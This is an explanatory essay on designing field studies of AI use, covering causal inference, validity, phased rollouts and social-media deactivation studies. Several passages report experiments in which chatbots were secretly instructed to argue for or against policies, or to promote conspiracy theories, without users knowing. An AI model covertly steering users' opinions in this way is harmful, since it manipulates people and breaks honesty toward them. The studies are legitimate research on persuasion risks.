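# How to design field studies of people using AI: lessons from the social sciences

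## What a field study of AI use is, and what the social sciences bring to it

A field study of AI use is a study of people using AI systems in their ordinary lives or work, usually over weeks or months. Researchers run such studies to find out how the systems affect people, such as whether a chatbot shifts their political opinions or an AI tutor raises their grades. Much of what researchers know so far comes from studies that pay people to do a short task.

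Research on political persuasion has examples of both. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) paid 76,977 British adults to chat with language models about politics, and in the treatment group the models were told to persuade them. Those conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and participants rated their agreement with political statements before and after. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters an AI assistant for everyday use. After four weeks of getting used to it, some of them spent eight more weeks with a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. Another group of the participants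 had a single, openly persuasive chat during the final questionnaire. The eight weeks of secret persuasion moved opinion about a tenth as far as that one chat.

That single chat was a survey experiment, in which researchers randomly assign people to a short task or conversation inside a questionnaire. In a field experiment, researchers also assign people at random, but study them as they go about their ordinary lives or work. In both, one group receives the treatment, the condition whose effect the researchers want to know, and another receives the control, the condition they compare it with. In an observational study, researchers don't assign people to conditions. They compare people who already use AI differently, such as heavy and light users.

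Observational comparisons are easy to misread. Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026), in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, give the example of a chatbot that offers more facts to people who ask about homework. If homework users also come back more often, factual answers will be correlated with heavy use in the logs. But adding facts to an answer about someone's relationship may not help the user, or may annoy them. The type of question is a confounder, meaning it affects both the supposed cause and the outcome. Analysts can adjust for the confounders they have measured, but Matthew Salganik writes in his textbook *Bit by Bit* that the list of possible ones is "essentially endless".

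In *Two dimensions of experiments*, a section of *Bit by Bit*, Salganik also places experiments on two scales, one from lab to field and the other from analog to digital. At the lab end, undergraduates perform odd tasks for course credit under near total control, while at the field end more typical people make real decisions in their usual surroundings. He illustrates the tradeoff with a pair of experiments by Correll, Benard and Paik (2007) on why American mothers earn less than childless women. In the lab, students rated near-identical résumés, some of which identified the applicant as a mother by mentioning a parent-teacher association. They recommended the mothers less often and offered them less money, largely because they rated them lower on competence and commitment. The researchers then sent fake applications to hundreds of real job openings, and mothers got fewer callbacks. The researchers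 could not ask the employers why, so nobody knows whether they had the same reasons as the students.

The digital line describes how much of an experiment runs on digital systems. A fully digital experiment uses them to recruit participants, randomize them, deliver the treatment and measure the outcome. Chatbot studies tend to be near that end, so they differ mostly on the other line, from lab to field. The nine-minute chats are close to the lab. The eight-week study is much closer to the field, but not all the way there, because Velez and colleagues built the platform themselves and paid people to hold at least ten conversations a week on it. Salganik sees the greatest opportunity in digital field experiments because they can reach millions of people, use records from before the treatment and follow outcomes for years. They still cannot study the past or causes that researchers cannot manipulate,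 and their ethical problems grow with their size.

### How random assignment identifies an effect

Causal inference means working out what a treatment did, as opposed to what merely accompanied it. Social scientists often do this in terms of potential outcomes. For example, a student would score Y(1) on her end-of-term exam with an AI tutor and Y(0) without one, so the tutor's effect on her score is Y(1) − Y(0). She can't go through the same term both with and without the tutor, so nobody ever observes both scores. Holland (1986) called this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

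Researchers get around it by estimating an average effect instead of the effect on each individual. *Causal Inference and Experimentation*, a chapter of Gerber and Green's (2012) textbook on field experiments, illustrates this with seven imaginary Indian villages. The treatment is having a woman head the village council, and the outcome is the share of its budget that the council spends on clean water.

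| Village | Share with a man as head, Y(0) | Share with a woman as head, Y(1) | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 15% | 5 |
| 2 | 15% | 15% | 0 |
| 3 | 20% | 30% | 10 |
| 4 | 20% | 15% | −5 |
| 5 | 10% | 20% | 10 |
| 6 | 15% | 15% | 0 |
| 7 | 15% | 30% | 15 |
| Average | 15% | 20% | 5 |

The true average effect is 5 percentage points. A real researcher would see only one of the two budgets in each row. Suppose Villages 3 and 7 choose women because their residents care about water, and the rest choose men. The researcher would find 30% in those two villages and an average of 14% in the other five, and would report an effect of 16 points, more than three times the true effect.

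If a lottery picks the two villages, every pair is equally likely, so on average the chosen villages resemble the others, both in the traits the researchers measured and in those they never considered. Across all 21 possible pairs, the difference between the groups averages exactly 5. A single draw can still give a difference far from 5, for example if the lottery happens to pick Villages 3 and 7. Such draws are common with seven villages, but an error that large is very unlikely with several thousand chatbot users.

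To compare effects across different scales, researchers often divide the difference between the groups by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. The single persuasive chat in the study by Velez and colleagues moved opinion by 0.49 points on a five-point scale. The standard deviation was about 1.36 points, so the effect was 0.49 / 1.36, or 0.36 standard deviations. The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.05 points, or 0.034 standard deviations. Effects measured this way depend on how much participants differed at the start. If their answers had varied half as much, the same 0.49 points would have been an effect of 0.72 standard deviations.

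Even with random assignment, the comparison rests on assumptions about the treatment, which statisticians group under the name "stable unit treatment value assumption". One is that participants do not affect each other. *Bit by Bit* describes an experiment in which researchers gave some productive Wikipedia editors an award called a barnstar. If an editor without one sees a friend's award and rivalry makes him edit more, or discouragement makes him edit less, his behavior no longer shows what would have happened without any awards. This is a spillover, and *10 Things to Know About Spillovers*, a guide from the research network EGAP, warns that ignoring spillovers can lead evaluators to greatly overestimate or underestimate what a program would do if everyone received it.

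Another assumption is that everyone who gets the treatment gets the same treatment. Otherwise, "the outcome under treatment" has no single meaning. The groups should also differ only in the treatment, which is why control patients in drug trials take a placebo pill. Velez and colleagues applied the same idea to conversation. While one group had a persuasive chat about basic income, the others chatted about their impressions of autumn.

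### Three kinds of validity

An experiment can satisfy all of this and still mislead. *Bit by Bit*, in its section on *Validity*, defines validity as the extent to which an experiment's results support a more general conclusion. Campbell introduced the distinction between internal and external validity in 1957. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) applied this distinction, together with construct validity, to interviews with 16 experts who run trials of how much AI improves people's performance.

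Construct validity is the match between what researchers did and the idea they claim to be studying. Suppose they want to study the effect of working with an AI partner. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) describes an experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues (2019) in which people repeatedly played a game in which each player is tempted to betray the other. Some played with a human and some with a bot, and the researchers told some people the truth about their partner and lied to the rest. The bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but not when people knew they were bots. If the researchers had varied only the partner and always told people the truth, they would have reported the effects of the machine's behavior and of people's feelings about machines as a single effect.

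A study has internal validity if the treatment caused the difference observed within it. In a trial of an AI tutor, internal validity would suffer if pupils with the tutor passed on its explanations to classmates without it. The classmates would improve too, which would narrow the gap between the groups and make the tutor look less effective than it is.

External validity is whether a result holds for other people, places and times. One of the experts whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed wanted to study how AI affects legal work, but recruited law students because lawyers' time was too expensive. It is then partly guesswork whether the students' gains would carry over to a law firm. *Bit by Bit* describes an older experiment that told households in about 300 Californian homes how their electricity use compared with their neighbors'. A version that added a hand-drawn smiling or frowning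 face cut consumption by 5%. That result was correct for those homes, but when a company mailed printed reports on the same model to 600,000 households, the cut was only 1.7%. In 101 further experiments it was smaller still, possibly because the utilities that joined early had greener customers.

### Where the methods come from

Economists began running field experiments online early. In a study published in 1999, David Lucking-Reiley sold pairs of identical *Magic: The Gathering* cards through an internet newsgroup under different auction rules. Auctions in which the price falls until somebody buys brought in 30% more than auctions in which the highest bidder pays their bid, contrary to theory and earlier laboratory results. In political science, Bond and colleagues (2012) tested on Facebook whether social information gets people to vote. They put 98% of participants in the treatment group,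 a split *Bit by Bit* criticizes because such a small control share makes the comparison less precise, whatever the total number of participants.

Researchers in human-computer interaction often ran the systems they studied. One group ran MovieLens, a film recommendation site, and Ling and colleagues (2005) emailed its members to test which appeals would make them rate more films. Members rated more when reminded that their tastes were unusual. They also rated more after a thank-you note sent when the experiment was over, which suggests that any contact brings people back and that a control group should get email too. By 2005, the field had also produced the HomeNet studies of early internet users.

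Much of this work got its name in *Life in the network*, where Lazer, Pentland and colleagues (2009) announced a "computational social science" built on records from phones, email and websites. It was already happening on a large scale at Google, Yahoo and the National Security Agency, and they worried that it might stay there, or that a few privileged academics would publish from private data that nobody else could check. They also thought that many research ethics boards were poorly equipped to judge whether someone could re-identify "anonymous" records. Facebook's experiment on users' emotions, published in 2014, raised the further problem of consent, because the users did not know they were taking part. A later review, *Computational social science obstacles and opportunities*, reported many new conferences and summer schools but still found the field's research ethics and data infrastructure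 "nascent". Research on AI has inherited the field's spread across disciplines. *AI Behavioral Science* (2026) describes work in computer science, economics, psychology and other disciplines, with different standards of evidence and little exchange between them.

### What AI changes

Two people assigned to use the same chatbot do not, strictly, receive the same treatment. Athey and colleagues treat each combination of user and query as effectively unique, and the same query can by chance produce a different answer a minute later. Researchers can define the treatment as access to the system, whatever it then produces. The effect of access is often what a school or an employer wants to know, but it doesn't show which feature of the answers was responsible. Athey and colleagues propose using the randomness in the answers to find out. For each exchange, the researcher also records an answer the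 model could have given but did not, and how likely it was relative to the one the user saw. Each exchange then becomes a small experiment on one person. Researchers can combine many of these to estimate the average effect of, for example, friendlier answers, though the estimate includes the effects of whatever else tends to accompany friendliness in that model's output.

The model may also change while the study is running. A cybersecurity researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun refusing far more requests after an update, and that the team could no longer get the old version. If an update reaches all participants at once, the comparison between groups can still be valid, but it now measures the effect of a changing system over those months. If it reaches some participants before others, the comparison may no longer be valid. Either way, the finding is soon outdated.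 In *Knowledge Decays*, Munger calls this a problem of temporal validity and argues that knowledge about online behavior now goes out of date faster than academics can accumulate it.

Most people already use AI. Velez and colleagues asked participants who had an assistant to bring a summary of their preferences written by it, to make switching easier. Everyone in the experiment, including the control group, used an assistant throughout, so the results compare one assistant with another, not with having none. Even where a no-AI group is possible, its members still have other tools. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues pointed out that programmers had autocomplete before they had AI coding assistants, so any measured benefit is a benefit over autocomplete.

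The control group can also get the treatment for free. Patients in a drug trial who do not receive the drug probably cannot get it elsewhere, but anyone with a phone can open a chatbot. Suppose a writing assistant raises every user's score by 6 points, and half the control group uses an equally good one. The gap between the groups falls to 3 points, and the assistant appears half as useful as it is. Rewarding participants for good work makes the task more like a real job, but it also gives the control group more reason to cheat.

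## Deciding whether the question needs a field study

Following people for months costs far more than paying them for one conversation, so researchers should first check that their question requires it. A field study is usually necessary if they don't know how often the interaction they care about happens. In a survey experiment it happens every time because researchers pay people to have it, but at home a user may never raise the subject, or may leave after two messages.

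The average effect on all users is a product:

average effect = share of users exposed × average effect on those exposed

Suppose 5% of a chatbot's users ever discuss a tax with it, and doing so moves their opinion of the tax by 10 points on a 100-point scale. The average opinion among all users then moves by 0.05 × 10, or half a point. A survey experiment measures only the 10-point effect, while a field experiment measures the half-point effect and, if the researchers keep records of the conversations, the 5% as well. This assumes that the chatbot has no effect on people who never discuss the tax with it, for example through friends who did.

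The 10 points are enough for some questions. Researchers can use a survey experiment to test whether one model persuades better than another, or whether facts work better than stories. But they need both factors to predict how far a company could shift its users' politics by secretly rewriting its chatbot's instructions.

Researchers can't always take one factor from a survey experiment and the other from usage records. A survey experiment gives the average effect on everyone who accepted the payment, while the formula needs the average effect on people who would have had the conversation anyway. Velez and colleagues point out that people who raise politics with a chatbot are probably the most politically engaged, and their opinions tend to be the hardest to change.

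### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

Velez and colleagues' experiment on universal basic income is useful here because it measured both factors in the same group of people. Their assistant had web search, file upload and voice, and ran on DeepSeek V3.2 unless the user switched to Claude Sonnet 5. During the four introductory weeks, the researchers paid participants to do weekly tasks with it, such as planning a trip or checking a political claim. Trust in the assistant rose slightly in those weeks, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

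In August 2026, they randomly assigned 1,422 people to the assistant with the hidden instruction, 632 to the ordinary assistant followed by the single open conversation, and 1,106 to a control group that had only the ordinary assistant.

The model had a hidden instruction to watch for talk of jobs, money, taxes, automation or poverty, and to work in one or two sentences for or against basic income, at most once per conversation. If no opening came up, it was to "let the conversation pass without mentioning it at all". A second model checked whether each insertion sounded natural. If an insertion in the last paragraph of a reply sounded forced, the software deleted that paragraph before the user saw it.

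The researchers picked basic income because it should have been an easy case. Few Americans have firm views on it, and it fits into many everyday conversations about work and money. Even so, eight weeks of hidden arguments had an effect of 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation. The researchers also treated one survey question, on paying every adult $1,500 a month, as if it were a ballot proposal. The hidden arguments would have shifted the vote by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

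Velez and colleagues had expected nearly everyone in the hidden-instruction group to come across basic income at least once. After five weeks, only a third had. They then added an economics story to each user's daily news digest and began suggesting conversation topics about the economy. By the end of the eight weeks, 60% of the group had been in at least one conversation where the assistant mentioned basic income. Even with these additions, the assistant mentioned it in only about 3.4% of the group's 92,308 conversations.

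All three groups got the new features, so the comparison between them is still fair. But the researchers had changed the platform to raise the share of people exposed to economics, and the 60% reflects that change. Before it, about 32 people a week encountered the subject for the first time. At that pace, roughly 40% would have been exposed by the end of the study, which is probably a better estimate for an assistant that nobody is nudging toward economics.

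A researcher who has only a percentage of conversations can't simply convert it into a percentage of people. The group averaged 65 conversations per person, and 3.4% of conversations contained a mention. If the mentions had been spread across conversations at random, about 89% of people would have seen at least one. The actual share was 60%, because some people kept giving the assistant openings and others almost never did.

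### Why the hidden arguments did so little

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the political danger of chatbots, mainly because people rarely have persuasive conversations with them in ordinary use. Judging by their numbers, though, rarity seems to be the smaller part of the explanation.

The 60% includes any mention of basic income, even when the assistant hedged or conceded points to the other side. Among people who answered the final questionnaire, the hidden instruction raised the share who met an actual argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. If those additional people had moved as far as people did in the open conversation (0.36 standard deviations), the average effect would have been 0.51 × 0.36, or about 0.18 standard deviations. The measured effect was 0.034, less than a fifth of that. So the effect is roughly halved because many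 people never met an argument, and something else reduces it by a further factor of about five.

A second check leads to the same conclusion. The researchers replayed each participant's conversations from the first four weeks with the hidden instruction switched on, to see how often the model would have found an opening. During the experiment, the third of people with the most predicted openings had an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, and the third with the fewest had 0.78. If each extra persuasive conversation had moved people as much as the open conversation did, the first group would have moved about 0.4 standard deviations further than the second. The researchers found no sign that people with more predicted openings moved further. The test is too imprecise to rule out a small effect from each additional argument, but it does rule out one as large as the open conversation's.

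The two treatments differed in more than frequency:

| | Hidden arguments over eight weeks | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the subject | The participant | The researchers |
| Share who met an argument against their view | 44% of the whole group | Nearly everyone |
| Words in sentences naming basic income, per conversation (median) | 54 | 212 |
| Time between the argument and the final questions | Up to eight weeks | None |
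| Effect in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |

The difference in length probably matters a good deal, because a remark about basic income in a conversation about rent is a much weaker treatment than several minutes of argument about it.

Timing probably matters too. Everyone in the open conversation answered the questions immediately afterwards, while someone in the other group might have seen the assistant's only remark on basic income in August and answered at the end of September. The hidden instruction had an effect of 0.099 standard deviations among people who had an opening for the subject within 24 hours of the final questionnaire, and 0.059 among those who had one within seven days. Participants chose when to chat about money, so these groups are not random, but the pattern fits an effect that fades within days.

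Secrecy alone does not seem to explain the smaller effect over the eight weeks. Earlier in the same study, Velez and colleagues had paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. For half of them, the assistant had a hidden instruction to argue that social media is good for mental health. This assistant moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations compared with a balanced one, about five times the effect of the eight weeks. The persuasion was hidden in both cases, but here the researchers had chosen the subject.

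A much smaller experiment also found a covert effect when researchers assigned the conversation. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 young adults in Hong Kong rate how immoral various acts were and then discuss some of them with a chatbot secretly set to change their rating. The ratings moved in the intended direction and were still shifted two weeks later, though participants found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than a neutral one. The chatbot always argued toward the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way when people answer a second time, which could have inflated the shift. Teng and colleagues report checks that rule this out, but the exact figures are still unreliable with so few people.

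The two factors in the product can also work against each other. People whose assistant had the hidden instruction were more likely to feel that it was trying to persuade them and less willing to keep using it, by about a tenth of a standard deviation each. Velez and colleagues also generated openly persuasive replies to the messages that had prompted a hidden argument. A model trained to predict which answers users like scored the open versions lower than the hidden ones. A company whose assistant argued harder would probably persuade more per conversation but have fewer conversations.

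Velez and colleagues name several limits, which suggest that the effect could be smaller or larger in other settings. They tested one issue, on which opinions should be easy to move, and paying people for weekly conversations creates more chances to steer them than ordinary use does. The effect could be even smaller on a polarized issue, among people using a chatbot for their own reasons. But their instruction to the model was deliberately restrained. They did not train it to be more persuasive or steer it toward biased sources, and participants knew from the consent form that they might see persuasive information. A company less worried about being caught could do more. The result is good evidence about one cautious way of steering users, but little evidence about a chatbot that brings up politics every day.

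### When the conversation is assigned

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) needed only the second factor in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, because they asked whether an AI persuades better than a skilled human once a conversation happens. Across four experiments, they collected 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal, discussed it with either a person or a model without being told which, and rated it again.

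The human persuaders included ordinary online workers, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, got about eight hours of paid preparation and earned bonuses for doing well against the AI. They moved opinion 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about something unrelated to politics. The AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

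The models wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the AI only tied with debaters the researchers had coached, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 to about 12 per conversation. Across all conditions, more claims were associated with more persuasion, whether or not the claims were accurate. This may also help explain the weak result in the eight-week study, since an assistant that adds two sentences to a conversation about something else can make very few claims.

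In the fourth experiment they measured donations instead of opinions. Each participant received a £1 bonus and, after the conversation, could give any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. So the AI's advantage extended beyond questionnaire ratings, although giving away part of an unexpected pound is easier than giving from one's own bank account.

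An effect found with an AI told to persuade people is also a poor estimate of the effect of an AI that people simply consult. In the Save the Children experiment, the researchers told the model to raise money and gave it a strategy for doing so. Cheung (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, instead had participants make a real donation decision after discussing it with an AI advisor, discussing it with a human advisor, or getting no advice. They rated the AI as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human, but their donations did not differ between the three conditions.

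Hackenburg and colleagues went back to their participants in September 2026. Among those who answered again, typically ten months after talking about a policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4. When people in the donation experiment got a new £1 bonus after about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave. The researchers take this as a reason to care about how often people talk with AI. They also note that digital messages differ far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are, and that few people outside a paid study will spend 14 minutes arguing about policy with a stranger by text.

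Reaching people also costs money. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that persuading people is easier than getting their attention, which is the bottleneck. He cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching voters, compared with $100 for traditional methods. AI therefore saves money, but much less than the low price of generating text might suggest.

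*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) goes further and argues that the strong results don't carry over to the real world, because there is no evidence of AI persuasion there. That absence is weak evidence, because nobody could notice a shift of 0.034 standard deviations without a control group, and the researchers who measured a shift of that size needed thousands of participants.

### An older version of the same disagreement

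Psychologists were arguing about this gap long before chatbots existed. In 1959 Carl Hovland tried to explain why experiments on persuasion found large effects but surveys of people exposed to a campaign found small ones. Experimenters often changed the opinions of a third to a half of their audience, while a survey of the 1940 American presidential election found that about 5% of people changed their position during the campaign.

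Hovland thought both results could be right, because experimenters and survey researchers were studying different situations. Everyone in an experiment hears the message, but in ordinary life people mostly listen to the side they already agree with, so a message reaches few people it could convert. Experimenters also tend to pick issues on which people's opinions can still change, and to ask for those opinions soon after the message. Survey researchers pick issues that people care about, and often ask much later, after the audience has discussed the message with family and friends.

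He knew from experience that an experiment did not have to take place in a laboratory. During the Second World War he had helped test films on American soldiers. *Experiments on mass communication*, the book about that research, describes large samples and realistic conditions in which the men did not know they were in an experiment. But the soldiers had to watch the films, so even these experiments fixed exposure at 100%.

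The surveys Hovland discussed had a different weakness, in that nobody had assigned people to hear or miss a campaign. Velez and colleagues could assign people at random and still let them choose what to talk about. They also asked every group the same questions about the same issue. This design removes two of Hovland's explanations, the choice of issue and the choice of audience, and leaves exposure, the strength of the message and the delay before measurement.

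### When another method is better

A survey experiment is the better choice when researchers want to compare versions of a system. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four such experiments with 3,996 Americans, who each discussed with an AI model a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The models could raise or lower belief in the theory, but they raised it much less when the researchers told them to use only accurate information. One model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote the theories. A developer choosing safeguards can use these comparisons without knowing how often conspiracy theories come up. Because the format was short, the researchers could also correct the false claims, which reversed the effect. A field study that gave people a chatbot promoting conspiracy theories for eight weeks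 would be much harder to justify.

Assigning people a conversation is also a good first test. If the assigned conversation has no effect, a field study of the same conversation will probably find nothing. The exceptions are effects that depend on repetition or on trust in a familiar assistant, since a single chat with an unfamiliar chatbot offers neither. Before launching their platform, Velez and colleagues ran a survey experiment with 1,000 people to confirm that both of their models could change minds about basic income, since they could not otherwise have told a weak treatment from a weak model.

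Researchers can also assign people to talk with an AI and then measure what they do in ordinary life. In *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) surveyed about 4,000 Americans on inflation. Some read about past inflation, some talked with an AI assistant for up to five minutes about what inflation meant for their spending, some did both and some did neither. People mostly asked about their household budgets, and the assistant generally told them to cut back. The advice changed how their inflation expectations affected their plans and their actual spending. This design is a good compromise when what people do after the conversation matters more than how they come to ask for advice.

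Researchers can use simulation to learn how a model will behave before any participant uses it. Velez and colleagues developed their hidden instruction by replaying the opening messages of real conversations and counting how often the model brought up basic income. With their first draft, the model did so four times as often when arguing for the policy as when arguing against it, and they fixed most of that imbalance before the experiment began.

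The same simulation overestimated exposure. On 100 new opening messages, the final instruction produced a mention in 23% to 30% of conversations, compared with 3.4% once people were using the assistant. One likely reason is that the replayed conversations came from the weeks when participants were doing paid tasks, some of them about economic data or political claims. Researchers also can't use this kind of simulation to find out whether a reader will change their mind.

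If the question is only how often something happens, analyzing existing logs is cheaper than any experiment and can cover far more people. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, shortly before the midterm elections. About 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a recommendation on how to vote.

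Such a count can also show that a planned field study would fail. Participants in the eight-week experiment held about 200,000 conversations. At a rate of 0.01%, only around 20 of those would have been requests for voting advice, far too few to measure its effect. Researchers would have to recruit people who already ask AI for voting advice, or assign participants to ask for it.

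## Finding a comparison when most people already use AI

A field study needs a group to compare AI users with, and people who do not use AI are becoming harder to find. About half of American adults used AI chatbots in February 2026, up from a third in 2024, according to Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026). In the same survey, 61% of adults under 30 used ChatGPT, but only 19% of those aged 65 or over did (Pew Research Center, *Majorities of adults under 50 now use ChatGPT*, 2026). Researchers who recruit non-users today will therefore get an older group, and probably one with more people who have considered AI and decided against it.

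There are four main ways to get a comparison:

| Design | Participants | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| Give access to non-users | People who do not use AI yet | The effect of starting to use AI |
| Change one feature | People who all use an assistant | The effect of that feature |
| Phase in access by date | Members of an organization that is introducing a tool | The effect of having the tool now instead of later |
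| Take access away | Existing users who agree to stop | The effect of a break from AI |

Changing one feature is usually the easiest option, because nobody has to give anything up. In the eight-week persuasion experiment, everyone had the same assistant and only the hidden instruction differed. But researchers can't detect an effect that all versions share. If a friendly chatbot and a neutral one both make their users lonelier by the same amount, the researchers will find no difference in loneliness between the two groups.

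### Starting and stopping have different effects

The effect of taking AI away from established users need not be the same size as the effect of giving it to new ones. Suppose an analyst writes 10 reports a week without AI and 12 a week in her first month with it. After a year she has learned to use it well and writes 14, but she is out of practice at writing alone. If someone then takes the AI away, she writes only 8, a drop of 6 compared with the initial gain of 2.

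Let Y(past, present) be her weekly output, with 1 for using AI and 0 for not using it:

- effect of starting = Y(0,1) − Y(0,0) = 12 − 10 = 2
- effect of having AI rather than losing it = Y(1,1) − Y(1,0) = 14 − 8 = 6
- effect of a year with AI rather than a year without = Y(1,1) − Y(0,0) = 14 − 10 = 4

The comparison in the last line assumes that she would have stayed at 10 reports without AI. People often want this comparison, but neither a short experiment on new users nor one on established users measures it. Past use could also have the opposite effect. If the AI had taught her to write faster on her own, an experiment that took it away would understate how valuable it had been.

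Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026), in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, estimated the effect of starting to use ChatGPT from browsing records rather than an experiment. The records came from American home devices between 2021 and 2024. They used each household's browsing before ChatGPT came out to measure how exposed it was to ChatGPT, then used that exposure to estimate the effect of adoption. Adopting ChatGPT substantially increased leisure browsing and left the time spent on productive tasks unchanged. The method works only if exposure changed later browsing solely through adoption. Even then, the estimate describes households taking up ChatGPT in its first two years, and the same households might not cut their leisure browsing if they lost ChatGPT now.

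### Introducing a tool at different dates

When an organization introduces a tool gradually, the people still waiting for it can serve as the comparison group. The experts whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested phased introductions as one remedy for the problems of AI trials. In a well-known example, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents, mostly in the Philippines, who answered technical questions from small American businesses by text chat. An assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-3 suggested replies, which the agents could use, edit or ignore.

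The company introduced the assistant mainly in the fall of 2020 and the following winter. Before using it, agents had to attend a three-hour online training session, and only two people taught these, so most agents had to wait. Managers sent members of the same team to different sessions to avoid disrupting service. In the average team, 5% of agents had the assistant in October 2020 and 70% had it in January 2021. The company had also budgeted for a limited number of users, so many agents never got it.

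Agents with the assistant resolved 2.5 problems an hour, while those who never got it resolved 1.7. Much of that gap existed already, because the agents who later got the assistant had been resolving 2.0 an hour without it. The researchers dealt with this by using a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = change among agents who got the tool − change over the same months among agents without it

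This removes any fixed difference between the two groups and anything that affects everyone at the same time, such as tax season. After also adjusting for how long each agent had been in the job, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that the assistant helped agents resolve 0.30 more problems an hour, an increase of 15%. Less skilled and less experienced agents gained 30%. The most skilled agents gained little speed, and the quality of their conversations fell slightly.

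The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that both groups would have changed by the same amount if nobody had received the tool. Managers could send their best agents to training first without violating this assumption, because the method compares each agent with her own past. The assumption would fail if managers first sent the agents who were about to improve fastest. The researchers checked for this by replacing each agent's start date with the date when the first person in her team got access, which depends less on the manager's opinion of her. The effects on the length and number of chats barely changed, but the gain in resolved problems rose from 0.30 to 0.55 an hour. So favoritism probably didn't create the gain, but the gain's size is less certain than the 15% figure makes it seem.

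The comparison also assumes that agents don't react before they get the tool. Someone who expects an assistant next month might stop studying the product manuals, and her lower output while waiting would exaggerate the later gain. Spillovers would also distort the estimate, for example if agents who were still waiting copied good phrases from colleagues who had the assistant. These agents worked individually, which makes spillovers less likely.

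Staggered dates create another problem if the effect grows over time. A standard regression can compare agents who got the tool in January partly with agents who got it in October. If the October group is still improving because of the tool, the regression subtracts that improvement from the January group's gain. Some estimators avoid such comparisons, and Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond got similar results with several of them. Output jumped in the first month, rose slightly in the second and then stayed level.

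In the same study, the assistant sometimes stopped working because of technical faults. During these outages, agents who had been using it still did better than they had before they got it, apparently because they had learned from it. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, found something similar within single conversations. Agents who had AI help at the start of a chat also responded faster in its later stages, when the assistant was no longer available. In both workplaces, switching the tool off and measuring the drop in performance would miss part of its effect.

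A researcher planning a phased introduction today should ask the organization to set the order by lottery, so that managers' choices don't bias the comparison. But people can still use other AI tools while they wait, which was hardly a concern in 2020, before ChatGPT existed.

### Paying people to leave Facebook

Social media researchers faced this problem earlier. By the time they wanted to know how Facebook affected people, nearly all potential participants were already using it. So they ran deactivation studies, in which researchers pay existing users of a technology to stop using it for a time.

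In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020), 2,743 American Facebook users named the lowest payment they would accept to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. A computer had already drawn an offer for each person. If the offer was higher than their price, they were paid the offered amount and had to deactivate. Otherwise, they kept using Facebook. People had good reason to name their true price, because a false one could only leave them with a deal they did not want or make them miss one they did.

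Almost everyone was randomly offered either $102 or nothing. Among the 61% who had asked for less than $102, chance alone determined who left Facebook. The researchers chose $102 because a pilot had shown that many people would ask for exactly $100.

More than 90% of the paid group stayed off Facebook. This freed an average of 60 minutes a day, and people reported spending more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. Their knowledge of the news was 0.19 standard deviations lower, their political views were 0.16 standard deviations less polarized, and their well-being was 0.09 standard deviations higher. Several weeks after the experiment, they were still using the Facebook app 22% less than the control group.

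*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger version, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. Academics ran it with Meta, which owns both platforms, before the 2020 presidential election. The researchers offered 27% of the users $150 to deactivate their accounts for six weeks. The control group received $25 to deactivate for the first week only.

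When the control group also takes a short break, everyone goes through the trouble of deactivating and knows the study is about leaving social media. People in the control group are then less likely to quit because they feel left out, or to answer differently because they have guessed what the researchers hope to find. But the comparison measures only the effect of the five additional weeks. If a single week away has a lasting effect, both groups will show it and the researchers will miss it.

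Leaving Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations, enough to move the median user from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. Leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041, but this was not statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the many other outcomes they had tested. Some of the people paid to leave logged back in, so these estimates apply to those who stayed away because of the payment.

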